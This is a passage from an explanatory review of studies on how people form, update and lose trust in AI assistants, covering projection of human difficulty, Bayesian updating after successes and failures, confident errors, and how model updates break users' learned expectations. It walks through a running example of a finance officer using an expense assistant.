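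Projection can also put people off a good assistant. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some useless answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot that is usually accurate. The answers were equally useless for everyone, but one group saw more absurd errors and the other saw more understandable ones. For example, if somebody asks which car seat to buy, neither an answer about where to install it nor one about baby food helps, but only the second sounds absurd. Participants who saw the more absurd errors lost more trust, and 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group.

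Newer models still have uneven abilities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1% of the time. People score 90.1% on the same test, according to the United Nations University.

A more recent Google study, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models in November on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly at the first attempt and had at least some success with every family. But on average they succeeded consistently, across repeated runs and all the variants, in only 85.8%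 of the families. So in about one family in seven, a user who saw a success would have been wrong to expect it every time. The researchers chose prompts partly because failure on them would be shocking, so models probably fail less often on easy tasks in general. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the findings are especially relevant to tasks such as reading photographed receipts.

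*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes the problem differently. After using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch, Mollick wrote that its unevenness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes it harder to describe. The two accounts are compatible, since someone trying a model that gets 97% of easy prompts right will seldom see it fail. But Mollick's version is worse for users, who can easily remember that an assistant can't read clocks but will find it much harder to form a rule about gaps like those Hong found when the leading models did ordinary office work.

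### How early the guesses form

In psychology, a mental model is a person's working idea of what a system does and how it does it. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied how 203 people formed such models. Each participant answered 16 sets of trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths, and after each set estimated how well another player had done. The other player was either a person or an AI, and the researchers matched the two for accuracy on each topic. Two-thirds of participants learned the true score after each estimate.

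Participants' estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that, but never reached the true scores. From the start, they expected the AI to do better than a person and its abilities to be more alike across topics, though the AI's abilities varied about as much as a person's. When a weak AI did worse than expected in the first round, people lowered their estimates for all four topics, including maths and video games, where their estimates were already too low. In the expense example, an officer making the same mistake would see errors on foreign claims and doubt the assistant's work on domestic ones too.

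*The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) proposes that media coverage and cultural stories prime people to trust or suspect a chatbot before they first use it, but offers no data. Using one doesn't necessarily correct a wrong expectation. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected simple tasks to take 43 seconds with AI, but the tasks took 86. They predicted 99 seconds without AI, close to the actual 94. They therefore expected AI to save them nearly a minute, but it saved about eight seconds. Participants who had first done some tasks with AI were more likely to believe in the speed-up than those who had worked alone.

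### Explaining how the assistant works

Explaining an assistant to people might correct their mistaken first ideas about it. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tried this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it generates and filters its suggestions. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with the assistant, which the researchers had set up to put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

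Rismani and colleagues expected the longer video, which explained the system more fully, to make people more careful. In a pilot with eight people, 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who had seen it contained mistakes, against 22% for the others. But in the main experiment, people who had seen the longer video accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters and handed in letters with more errors, even though they understood the system better. They also found the assistant easier to use, though that difference disappeared after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much.

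That explanation is plausible but far from established. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and an alternative analysis, based on the share of accepted suggestions that were faulty, was not statistically significant. A smaller share of the people who saw the longer video were native English speakers (42% against 67%), although the researchers found no sign that this accounted for the result. The two groups were also similar in how often they asked for suggestions, how much they edited them, and how raters judged the relevance, flow and tone of their letters. The experiment gives little reason to expect that teaching people how language models work, rather than where they tend to go wrong, will make them better at catching mistakes.

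### What a new feature suggests

When a "pay this claim" button appears in the expense assistant, the officer may infer that the assistant can pay claims properly. No study appears to have directly tested whether people treat a new feature as evidence that it works. The closest is *AI enhances our performance* (2023), in which participants expected a sham AI to improve their performance on a letter-recognition task, even after reading a negative description of it. This suggests that the words "AI support" alone can raise expectations, but the participants weren't judging a new button in a product they already used.

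Whether the officer *should* draw the inference depends on what the developer holds back. Suppose half the features a developer builds are dependable, and it releases 90% of those. If it releases only 10% of the undependable ones, a released feature has a 90% chance of being dependable. If it releases 60% of them, the chance is only 60%, hardly better than the 50% before the button appeared. People used to ordinary software, where a "print" button nearly always prints, may be assuming that the developer holds back most undependable features. An assistant can also attempt many tasks that nobody designed as features, and the fact that it attempts a task is even weaker evidence that it can do it dependably.

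### When guessing from people makes sense

There is a good case for starting from what one knows about people. Dreyfuss and Raux express projection as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the projection. They show that the formula can result when a sensible person combines a vague impression of which tasks are hard for AI with a starting assumption based on people. The vaguer the impression, the more weight the starting assumption deserves, so a newcomer with no information relies almost entirely on it.

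The starting assumption also works better in some fields than in others. METR's time horizons depend on it, and across a wide range of software tasks, those that take people longer are harder for AI. The 2023 maths test found no such connection. Even where the assumption holds, people should give it less weight as they see more results, but 45% of those who used the chatbot-like AI still hadn't found the best division of work after 60 rounds.

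Developers could also make assistants that succeed and fail where people expect. Vafa and colleagues define the best model as the one that lets people infer most reliably where it will succeed, and Dreyfuss and Raux suggest training models with human expectations in mind. For the imaginary model that can't do single-variable calculus, the ideal fix is to teach it. Making it refuse all calculus would also match expectations, but would lose 100 right answers to avoid 100 wrong ones. Refusing only the questions it can't answer would be better, if it could recognise them. Developers would also have to decide whose expectations to match. Vafa and colleagues measured an average across participants, and warn that people's expectations may differ and may change as they learn more about these systems.

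## How does trust change as people see successes and failures?

The finance officer starts with a guess about how often the expense assistant will be right. Each claim that turns out right or wrong is evidence that should move this expectation towards the assistant's actual success rate. A standard statistical rule gives how far it should move, and researchers compare how far people's expectations move with this rule to find out whether people learn too slowly or overreact.

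### A benchmark for learning from results

The rule, called Beta-Bernoulli updating, treats a person's starting guess as if it came from earlier trials:

expected accuracy = (S × p0 + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

Here p0 is the starting guess, S is its strength, counted in imaginary earlier trials, and c and f are the numbers of successes and failures the person has seen since.

Suppose the officer expects the assistant to be right 70% of the time, and holds that view about as firmly as if it came from ten claims. Then p0 is 0.7 and S is 10, equivalent to seven imaginary successes and three imaginary failures. If the assistant gets eight of the next ten claims right, the officer's estimate should rise to (7 + 8) ÷ 20, or 75%. If the officer has instead seen only one claim, and it was wrong, the estimate should drop to 7 ÷ 11, or about 64%.

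A first success would have raised the estimate only to 73%. A failure moves it about twice as far because failure is more surprising to someone who expects success, so a stronger reaction to failure isn't necessarily a bias. Each result also changes the estimate less as results accumulate. After 300 clean payments, the officer would expect a 99% success rate, and one failure would then lower that estimate by only a third of a percentage point.

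How far trust should fall after a failure depends on S, the firmness of the starting guess. After the same first failure, an officer with an S of 2 should drop from 70% to 47%, while one with an S of 50 should drop only to 69%. Both are following the rule, so we can't tell whether a user has reacted too little or too much without some idea of how firm their starting guess was. The rule assumes that the assistant's success rate stays fixed and that the claims are alike.

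### Sluggish trust and fragile trust

People's trust might differ from the benchmark by being sluggish, moving too little after any result, or fragile, falling too far after a failure. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) offers a version of the formula that can describe both by giving successes and failures different weights. The table uses the officer's starting guess of 70% with an S of 10.

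| | After a first success | After a first failure | After eight successes and two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: each result counts as 1 | 73% | 64% | 75% |
| Sluggish: each result counts as ½ | 71% | 67% | 73% |
| Fragile: a success counts as 1, a failure as 3 | 73% | 54% | 63% |

The fragile officer ends up below 70% although the assistant did better than expected.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes a sharp fall in trust after automation fails. It reports that trust regularly responds more strongly to failure than to success and tends to settle down with repeated use. The plain benchmark produces both patterns in anyone who starts above 50%, so they don't prove that trust is fragile. Trust also changes differently from person to person, and *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorted users of a threat detector into three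 types according to how their trust changed.

### Learning at half speed

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) compared people directly with the benchmark. They had 240 American adults work with a simulated assistant on ten grammar checks, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures. A script made the assistant right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and the order of the tasks varied. On each trial, participants either let the assistant answer or answered themselves. They then saw the correct answer and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

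To estimate S, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. Someone at 70% who expects to drop to 64% after an error has an S of about 10. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only 52% as far as the benchmark based on their own forecasts. That figure uses fewer than half of the trials because many participants gave incoherent answers to the hypothetical questions. Looser inclusion rules gave similar results of 47% to 49%.

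Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A participant who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher than someone else's started the next about three or four points higher. Some of this may be general optimism, since people who were more inclined to trust automation began every task with higher expectations. But experience carried over too, since the assistant's accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting belief, apparently through the impression it left.

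Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over between tasks as an error because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the assistant was the same throughout and a person who doesn't know how its abilities vary can reasonably treat success at one task as weak evidence about another. Here that evidence was misleading for anyone who went from pictures, at 90%, to grammar, at 30%.

With self-confidence held constant, 10 more points of belief in the assistant raised the odds that people let it answer by about 21%. Self-confidence had the opposite effect, with 10 more points lowering the odds by about 14% when belief in the assistant was held constant. A carry-over of three or four points in belief would change the odds by only 6% to 8%, so although carry-over is real, its effect on any one decision is probably small.

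### An unmoved report need not mean an unmoved belief

On average, people's beliefs move about half as far as they should after feedback. This seems to be because many belief reports don't change at all, while the rest move almost as far as they should. When Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), they found that 67.3% of reports didn't change after feedback. The updating slope, which would be 1 if people matched the benchmark, was 0.494 across all reports and 0.949 among those that changed.

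The study recorded beliefs as positions on a slider, and people may leave a slider alone when their belief has shifted only slightly. The results therefore do not establish that people ignore most of the evidence and learn almost perfectly from the rest.

Suppose the officer, now at 75% after ten claims, follows the benchmark exactly but reports beliefs to the nearest five points. Three more successes would raise the belief to 76.2%, 77.3% and 78.3%, but the reports would stay at 75 twice and then jump to 80. If the eleventh claim had been wrong, the belief would have fallen to 71.4% and the report to 70 immediately. Rounding can therefore make an officer who is learning steadily look stubborn, and make failures seem to matter more than they do.

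The same example shows why 0.949 is not an estimate of how fast people learn. An analysis of only the reports that moved includes the jumps but leaves out the earlier steps where the reports didn't change. Biswas and colleagues make the same point, and say their data can't separate real inertia from rounding, tiredness or lack of interest in small changes.

Participants who never changed their reported belief finished less well calibrated. On average, their reports were 29.5 points away from the assistant's true accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for everyone else. This difference doesn't show that their beliefs stayed the same, because an unchanged report keeps its initial error even if the person's belief has changed.

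Another experiment suggests that people tend not to change their estimates when new information agrees with them. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, then showed them an AI's recommendation. When people already put the chance above about 62%, a recommendation of "over 21" made no detectable difference to their estimates on average. They changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a firm opinion. The experiment measured beliefs about a stranger's age, not about the AI, but a user who already trusted an AI and updated in the same way would keep the same level of trust through a run of successes and lower it after a failure.

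### A few confidently wrong answers

The best-known evidence for fragile trust in AI comes from a betting game. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, showed participants 60 invented questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the result. For one group, the AI behaved normally for ten questions, gave five wrong answers with high confidence, and behaved normally for the last 45. This group bet about 5 cents a question, while a group that never saw the five errors bet 7 cents. They also judged the AI's answers less accurately (78% against 89%) and earned less.

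The bets hardly recovered after people saw confident errors. When the researchers varied the number of these errors, those who saw five errors bet an average of 5.4 cents up to the fortieth question and 5.3 cents after it, while those who saw none bet 6.6 and 6.8 cents. By the end, people who had seen five errors could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the others (90% of the time against 92%), but they still bet less on their judgements.

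The benchmark gives a rough idea of how much of this was reasonable. With a starting guess of 70% and an S of 10, a person who has seen seven right answers in ten should lower their estimate sharply, from 70% to 56%, after five straight errors. Over 45 more questions at the usual success rate, the estimate should climb back to about 65%. The comparison is loose because bets reflect people's confidence in their own judgement as well as their opinion of the AI.

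Participants had another good reason to lower their bets. In the rest of the game, the AI never stated a confidence above 55% when it was wrong, so participants could learn that its confident answers were right. But it stated a confidence of 70% or more for all five errors. Five extra mistakes are weak evidence about the accuracy of an AI that is wrong 30% of the time anyway, but these five showed that its confidence could mislead.

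One confident error did not lower bets by a statistically significant amount. Three lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents, and the effect was no larger with seven or nine. Five correct answers given with low confidence lowered bets less than five confident errors did, but reduced later earnings almost as much.

Distrust also spread from one subject to another. When the confident errors were all in maths or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. The carry-over between grammar, travel and pictures is consistent with this.

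*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured people's trust in a construction robot. The average trust rating was 65 before people saw the robot work, 77 after it delivered materials successfully and 57 after it then failed. A sad face and an apology restored 44% of the loss. The drop is close to what the benchmark predicts for people with very weak starting guesses, although it makes trust look fragile. If the ratings are percentages, the rise after the success implies an S of about 2, and the failure should then have lowered trust to 58. The drop should have been smaller in a second task, when people had more experience to draw on, but it was 20 points again, so weak starting guesses don't explain everything.

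### Relearning what an AI's confidence means

People who find that an AI's confidence misleads them can work out what it actually indicates, instead of just betting less. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge, over 50 trials, whether an AI had correctly identified the more common colour in a cloud of moving dots. Each cloud had equal numbers of both colours, so participants could rely only on the AI's stated confidence and the feedback after each trial. The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence.

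| The AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed: higher when the AI was wrong | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the participant's estimate of the chance that it is right, then:

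log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

The term b is baseline trust, and w is how much weight the person gives the AI's confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to how surprising the result was. Participants began with a b of about 0.6, so they treated a stated confidence of 50% as about 65%. With the overconfident AI, b fell to −1.9, and they treated the same 50% as about 13%.

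Baseline trust in the overconfident AI changed faster after errors than after right answers, while baseline trust in the underconfident AI changed faster after right answers. This is evidence against a fixed tendency to overreact to failure. People seem to have learned most from whichever result was more informative about the AI's bias.

Many participants did not learn to interpret reversed confidence. In that condition, 44% were no more than 60% accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. Like everyone else, these non-learners began by assuming that high confidence was a good sign. By the end, their average w was close to zero, meaning they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not learned to treat it as a bad one.

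The task was also unusually easy to learn. In the three ordinary conditions, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one more than 99% of the time. For the agents in the Princeton reliability study, this was true only 54% to 75% of the time, so their users have far less to learn from, no matter how an interface displays the confidence.

### An assistant that was wrong every time

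Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how an assistant's past errors affect people's reliance on it when it can argue for its answers. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, they discussed a question they had been very unsure of, and the model always disagreed with them.

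After the model had given four right answers, 95% of students switched to its answer. After a mixed record 80% switched, and after four wrong answers 61% still did. Given how unsure the students were, about 40% would have switched by chance. Students rated the consistently wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them followed it, which is another case of reliance without much trust.

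Judged against the benchmark, these students did better than the headline figure suggests. Someone who starts out expecting 80% accuracy, with an S of 10, should still expect 57% after four straight errors. A person with almost no idea of the answer does well to follow an adviser who is probably right more often than not. But the students missed that when there are only two options, an assistant that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because they can choose the opposite. As with reversed confidence, people found it easier to discount a bad signal than to use it in reverse.

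Students with firm opinions were harder to move. A later experiment ended with the question each student had answered correctly and felt surest about. With feedback, an assistant that had been right four times persuaded 67% of them to abandon their correct answer. One that had been wrong four times persuaded 21%, which was not significantly above chance.

People relied heavily on the assistant from the start, although the researchers had expected them to begin wary and gain trust as it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, people sided with the model in 83% of first disagreements and, after a perfect record, in 90% of final ones. The rise was not statistically significant, but a starting point of 83% left little room for one. After a mixed record, people sided with the model in 55% of final disagreements. Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in these systems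 rather than gain it, though one of their exploratory comparisons, which adjusted for how often the model was arguing for the truth, found a gain.

These figures shouldn't be applied directly to everyday assistants, because the model's answers were meant to persuade, most of the samples consisted of students, and participants weren't rewarded for correct answers.

### Which conditions favour which picture?

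The failures differed between the experiments. In the grammar, travel and picture tasks, the assistant made errors at random and gave no sign of how sure it was. In the betting game, five errors came in a row, each presented with high confidence. The reanalysis of belief reports also found that people were more likely to move the slider when a result was far from what they expected. The same person can therefore respond slowly to routine results and strongly to a surprising one. The parents who lost more trust in a chatbot after absurd mistakes than after understandable ones fit this pattern.

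Reliance can also change more slowly than trust, as it did for the unsure students. The finance officer can review a claim by hand, and so can act on a loss of trust more easily than someone with no better source.

The better starting assumption is that trust changes slowly after routine errors, especially when users start with high expectations and can't easily find the answer elsewhere. Trust is more likely to be fragile when the assistant confidently makes obvious errors close together. There is little evidence that such damage lasts. The betting game took less than seven minutes on average, and a loss of trust that persists through 45 questions in one sitting may be gone by the following week.

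### Learning without feedback

Nearly all these results come from people who learned immediately whether the assistant was right. When Jones and colleagues also ran their experiment without feedback, the assistant's record no longer had a clear effect. The assistant persuaded 90% of unsure students after four right answers and 89% after four wrong ones. Among students who were sure of a correct answer, it persuaded 38% after a perfect record and 48% after a consistently wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

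Without feedback, these students accepted false claims less often than true ones in the early conversations, and those in the first of these groups also rated the consistently wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the reliable one. But they relied on the wrong assistant just as much at the end, so spotting doubtful answers didn't make them doubt later ones.

Biswas and colleagues defend the use of immediate feedback by arguing that many real tasks provide it. A programmer can run the code, and a writer can look at a corrected sentence. The laboratory results may be a fair guide for these users. Advice on diet, careers or investments is different because the outcome may take years to appear and may have many other causes.

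Work like the officer's falls in between, and its feedback is selective. Suppose the assistant makes 100 payments and gets 10 wrong, five too low and five too high. Employees who receive too little complain, while those who receive too much may not notice or may keep quiet. The officer hears of five errors and counts 95 successes. Starting from 70% with an S of 10, the benchmark then gives an expected accuracy of 93%, but the full record would give 88%. An officer who looks less closely over time will miss even more errors. To apply the formula properly, the officer should count only payments that have been checked and that were selected regardless of complaints. If the officer checks 20 at random and finds 18 correct, the estimate is 83%. This estimate is less precise because it uses fewer payments, but it doesn't depend on who complains.

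## What happens to trust when the assistant is updated or gains a feature?

The finance officer's knowledge of the expense assistant comes from the version that has sorted the claims so far. An update, meaning any change to the model, its tools or its features that alters what the assistant does, can immediately make some of that knowledge wrong. The new version may well be better on average, but the officer decides what to check based on where the assistant fails, and an update can change where that happens.

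### How a more accurate assistant can let more errors through

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that making an AI more accurate can make the person and the AI perform worse as a team. Their workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and over a year the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these mistakes and may keep accepting its predictions for those patients.

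The same thing can happen with expense claims. The old version sorts 80 out of 100 claims correctly, and the officer has learned which 80 need no check. The new version sorts 90 correctly, but 7 of its 10 errors are among those 80.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right (officer doesn't check) | 73 | 7 | 80 |
| Old version wrong (officer checks) | 17 | 3 | 20 |
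| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

After the update, the assistant makes half as many errors, but the number of errors that nobody checks rises from 0 to 7. The officer also still reviews by hand 17 claims that the assistant now gets right. The update has therefore led the officer to rely on the assistant too much for some claims and too little for others.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

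compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right = 73 ÷ 80 = 91%

The example doesn't depend on bad luck, because if the new version's 10 errors had fallen at random, about 8 would have been among the 80 trusted claims. In general, if an update's errors are unrelated to the old version's, its compatibility equals its accuracy.

New errors harm a user only in cases they have stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues therefore call an update locally compatible if it adds no errors where a particular user trusts the AI, and globally compatible if it adds none anywhere. A developer with millions of users can't track when each one trusts the AI, so in practice it can only try to keep the overall score high.

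To test how updates affect people's results, the researchers built a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The defects were random, so players couldn't learn to spot them, but they could learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice lost 16. Players could also press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting all its advice earned 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average.

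Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, Marvin now made mistakes on only some of the objects it used to get wrong, for example small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These players earned more than they would have without the update. For others, Marvin began to make mistakes on objects it used to get right, and these players earned less than they would have without the update. Their earnings dropped after the update, then levelled off as they learned the new pattern.

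Under the game's payoffs, the officer would earn 80 × 4 = 320 cents per 100 expense claims with the old version. With the new version and the old habits, the officer would earn only 73 × 4 − 7 × 16 = 180 cents. An officer who learned exactly where the new version fails would earn 360 cents, so the update is worth having once the officer has learned this.

Players found out immediately whenever Marvin misled them. An officer who learns of wrong decisions only through complaints would take much longer to adjust. But few people can describe a real assistant's weak spots as precisely as "blue squares", so an update would invalidate less of what they know.

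### How often updates lose old successes

Bansal and colleagues also trained simple programs to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved all of them, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%.

Language models can lose a lot of old successes too. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small models whose weights anyone can download. These are some of their results:

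| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Old right answers lost | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School maths | +3.1 | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | School maths | +35.6 | 4.9% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Multiple-choice knowledge | +2.1 | 29.3% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Multiple-choice knowledge | −0.6 | 29.1% | 70.9% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Competition maths | +1.8 | 55.2% | 44.8% |

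We can't tell much about compatibility from the change in accuracy. Mistral's new version did slightly better at competition maths than the old one, but it failed more than half of the problems the old one had solved. The old version had solved fewer than one problem in ten, though, and some of those successes may have been luck.

All these models date from 2023 to 2025 and are far weaker than today's leading assistants. Greater accuracy leaves less room for new errors. If both versions are right at least 97% of the time, compatibility can't be lower than about 97%, so the danger is greatest on tasks where an assistant is useful but still often wrong.

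Some apparent losses are just variation from one run to the next. To separate real changes from this variation, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two pairs of small models 2,000 questions ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, but 11.0% of questions had become reliably easier and 10.3% reliably harder. It improved in economics, law and psychology and got worse at physics. A comparison using one answer per question missed 42% of the real changes, and a quarter of the changes it found were noise.

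### Training a model to keep its old successes

Developers usually train a model to minimize a loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse. Ordinary loss treats an error the same way whether it is old or new. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new ones:

total loss = L + λ × D

Here L is the ordinary loss. D, called dissonance, equals L on examples the old version got right and zero on the rest. The developer chooses λ. If λ is 0, training ignores the old version, and if it is 1, an error on an example the old version got right adds twice as much to the total loss as the same error on any other example.

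In their three prediction tasks, raising λ at first improved compatibility considerably with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point accuracy fell more steeply. Training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, because the old version was less accurate and its probabilities were unreliable.

*MUSCLE* (2024) applied the idea to language models by training a small add-on for compatibility. According to Cacioli, this cut new errors by up to 40%.

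A developer could also keep the old version running and send it the requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this in three cases, sending back the riskiest 10% of requests. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one case, stayed the same in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third. The gains are small because the old version gets some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. The researchers chose the warning signals after seeing the results, so a real system would probably do worse.

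### Do people notice when the model changes?

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested this with software that identifies people in photographs from the American Civil War. They gave 252 online participants eight portraits each. For every portrait, a facial recognition model produced a ranked list of similar faces, and participants looked for other pictures of the same person. The software randomly used either a 2017 or a 2021 model without telling them. After each search, participants rated the model's accuracy and said whether it was the same one as last time.

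The old model returned 378 faces on average and the new one returned 20. Even so, participants were right about whether the model had changed only 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. They noticed 57% of real changes, but they also reported a change 62% of the time when the model had stayed the same. The researchers conclude that people are better at spotting a change than at spotting its absence. A simpler explanation is that participants tended to say "different" whether or not the model had changed.

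They seem to have judged mainly by how accurate the results felt. Neither the number of faces nor the waiting time significantly affected their answers, although the screen showed both figures for each of the two searches and the researchers had slowed some searches to 12 seconds. The finding about perceived accuracy is less certain than the detection rates because the paper describes the direction of the effect inconsistently.

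Participants judged accuracy largely by their own success. Each match they found raised their rating by about 24 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and each face they rejected lowered it by 7. They rated the new model 34 on average and the old one 18, without knowing which was which. People can apparently notice better results without realizing that the model has changed.

With the new model, participants also spent about 17 seconds less on each search, scrolled past 12 fewer faces and compared one fewer pair. They took slightly longer over each comparison, and their odds of declaring a match were 46% higher. Merely believing that the model had changed made almost no difference, except that they scrolled past two more faces.

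| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of declared matches that were correct | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Share of available matches that participants found | 56.1% | 62.6% |
| False matches when no correct one was available | 25.4% | 27.5% |

Only the middle row shows a statistically significant difference. Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, and at one point say there was none, but their measure leaves out much of the benefit because it counts only matches that the model had included in its list. In their benchmark on these portraits, the new model retrieved 76% of correct matches and the old one 54%. Multiplying these rates by the share of listed matches that people found gives a rough estimate that people would find 48% of all existing matches with the new model and 30% with the old one.

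So this silent update probably helped, while the incompatible update in the Marvin game did harm. The photo searchers were new to the task and inspected the results themselves, so they had not formed a habit of accepting certain kinds of result unchecked.

### What people believe about a new version

The same researchers then studied ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website that had added the new model and let people switch between it and the old one. The users knew which model was new but not how it differed. Over two weeks, each investigated ten photographs and kept a diary. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and a combination for 19. Some liked the shorter lists, while others enjoyed searching through hundreds of faces.

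The users also developed theories about how the models worked, and these often conflicted. One thought the new model focused on facial hair, another on eyes and noses, and a third on hairstyles. Two believed the old model paid attention to hats. Another user decided the new model was reading words written on the photographs. Some thought the new model was faster, though both took the same time.

Ten enthusiasts are a small sample, but their diaries suggest that when a model is labeled only "new", people make up their own theories about how it differs. Those theories can affect what they check. Someone who thinks a model ignores hats may look less carefully at pictures of men wearing them.

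### Showing people what changed

People can judge an update better if they see a case where the old and new versions behave very differently. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people train a character in a simple computer game, where it scored points by collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants corrected its moves over five rounds. After each round, the researchers offered a replacement from a set of ready-made characters, chosen to fit the corrections. In the group that received every update automatically, with only a text notice, 65% of the replacements did better than the previous character across 18 game boards.

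The other three groups watched the old and new characters side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board where participants had made their corrections, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two characters' scores differed most.

When the update had made the character worse overall, people who saw the board with the biggest difference made the right choice 73% of the time, compared with 42% for those who saw the familiar board, who mostly chose to keep the worse character. The familiar board was better only for judging whether the character had improved on that board. The groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen, so asking users whether an explanation helped wouldn't have revealed the difference in their choices.

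The experiment doesn't show how well people judge an update from a notice alone, because the group that got one couldn't reject anything. It also used a game with a clear score, which made the most revealing board easy to find. Most work with an assistant has no such score, but a company can still look for cases where the old and new versions disagree. In the expense example, the two versions must disagree on at least 24 of the 100 claims, the 7 that are newly wrong and the 17 that are newly right. The officer would find all seven new errors by reviewing only the disagreements.

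### How much should the old record count?

An assistant's past results are still useful evidence after it changes, because much of its behaviour usually stays the same, but counting them in full makes the user too confident. A compromise is to multiply the numbers of old successes and failures by a weight w between 0 and 1 before adding new results. Statisticians call this a power prior because it is equivalent to raising the probability of the old data to the power w.

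The calculation is otherwise the Beta-Bernoulli rule for learning from results. With a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely at the start and adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, it becomes:

estimate = (1 + w × old successes + new successes) ÷ (2 + w × all old results + all new results)

Suppose the old version got 95 claims right and 5 wrong.

| Weight on old results | Estimate | 95% range | Chance the true rate is below 85% | Estimate after one new failure |
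|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 89% to 98% | 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 76% to 99% | 16% | 87% |
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% | 85% | 33% |

At a weight of 0.2, the estimate falls by only three points, but the range is more than twice as wide. The officer can still expect the assistant to do well, but can no longer rule out a success rate of 80%. The next few results also matter more, as the last column shows.

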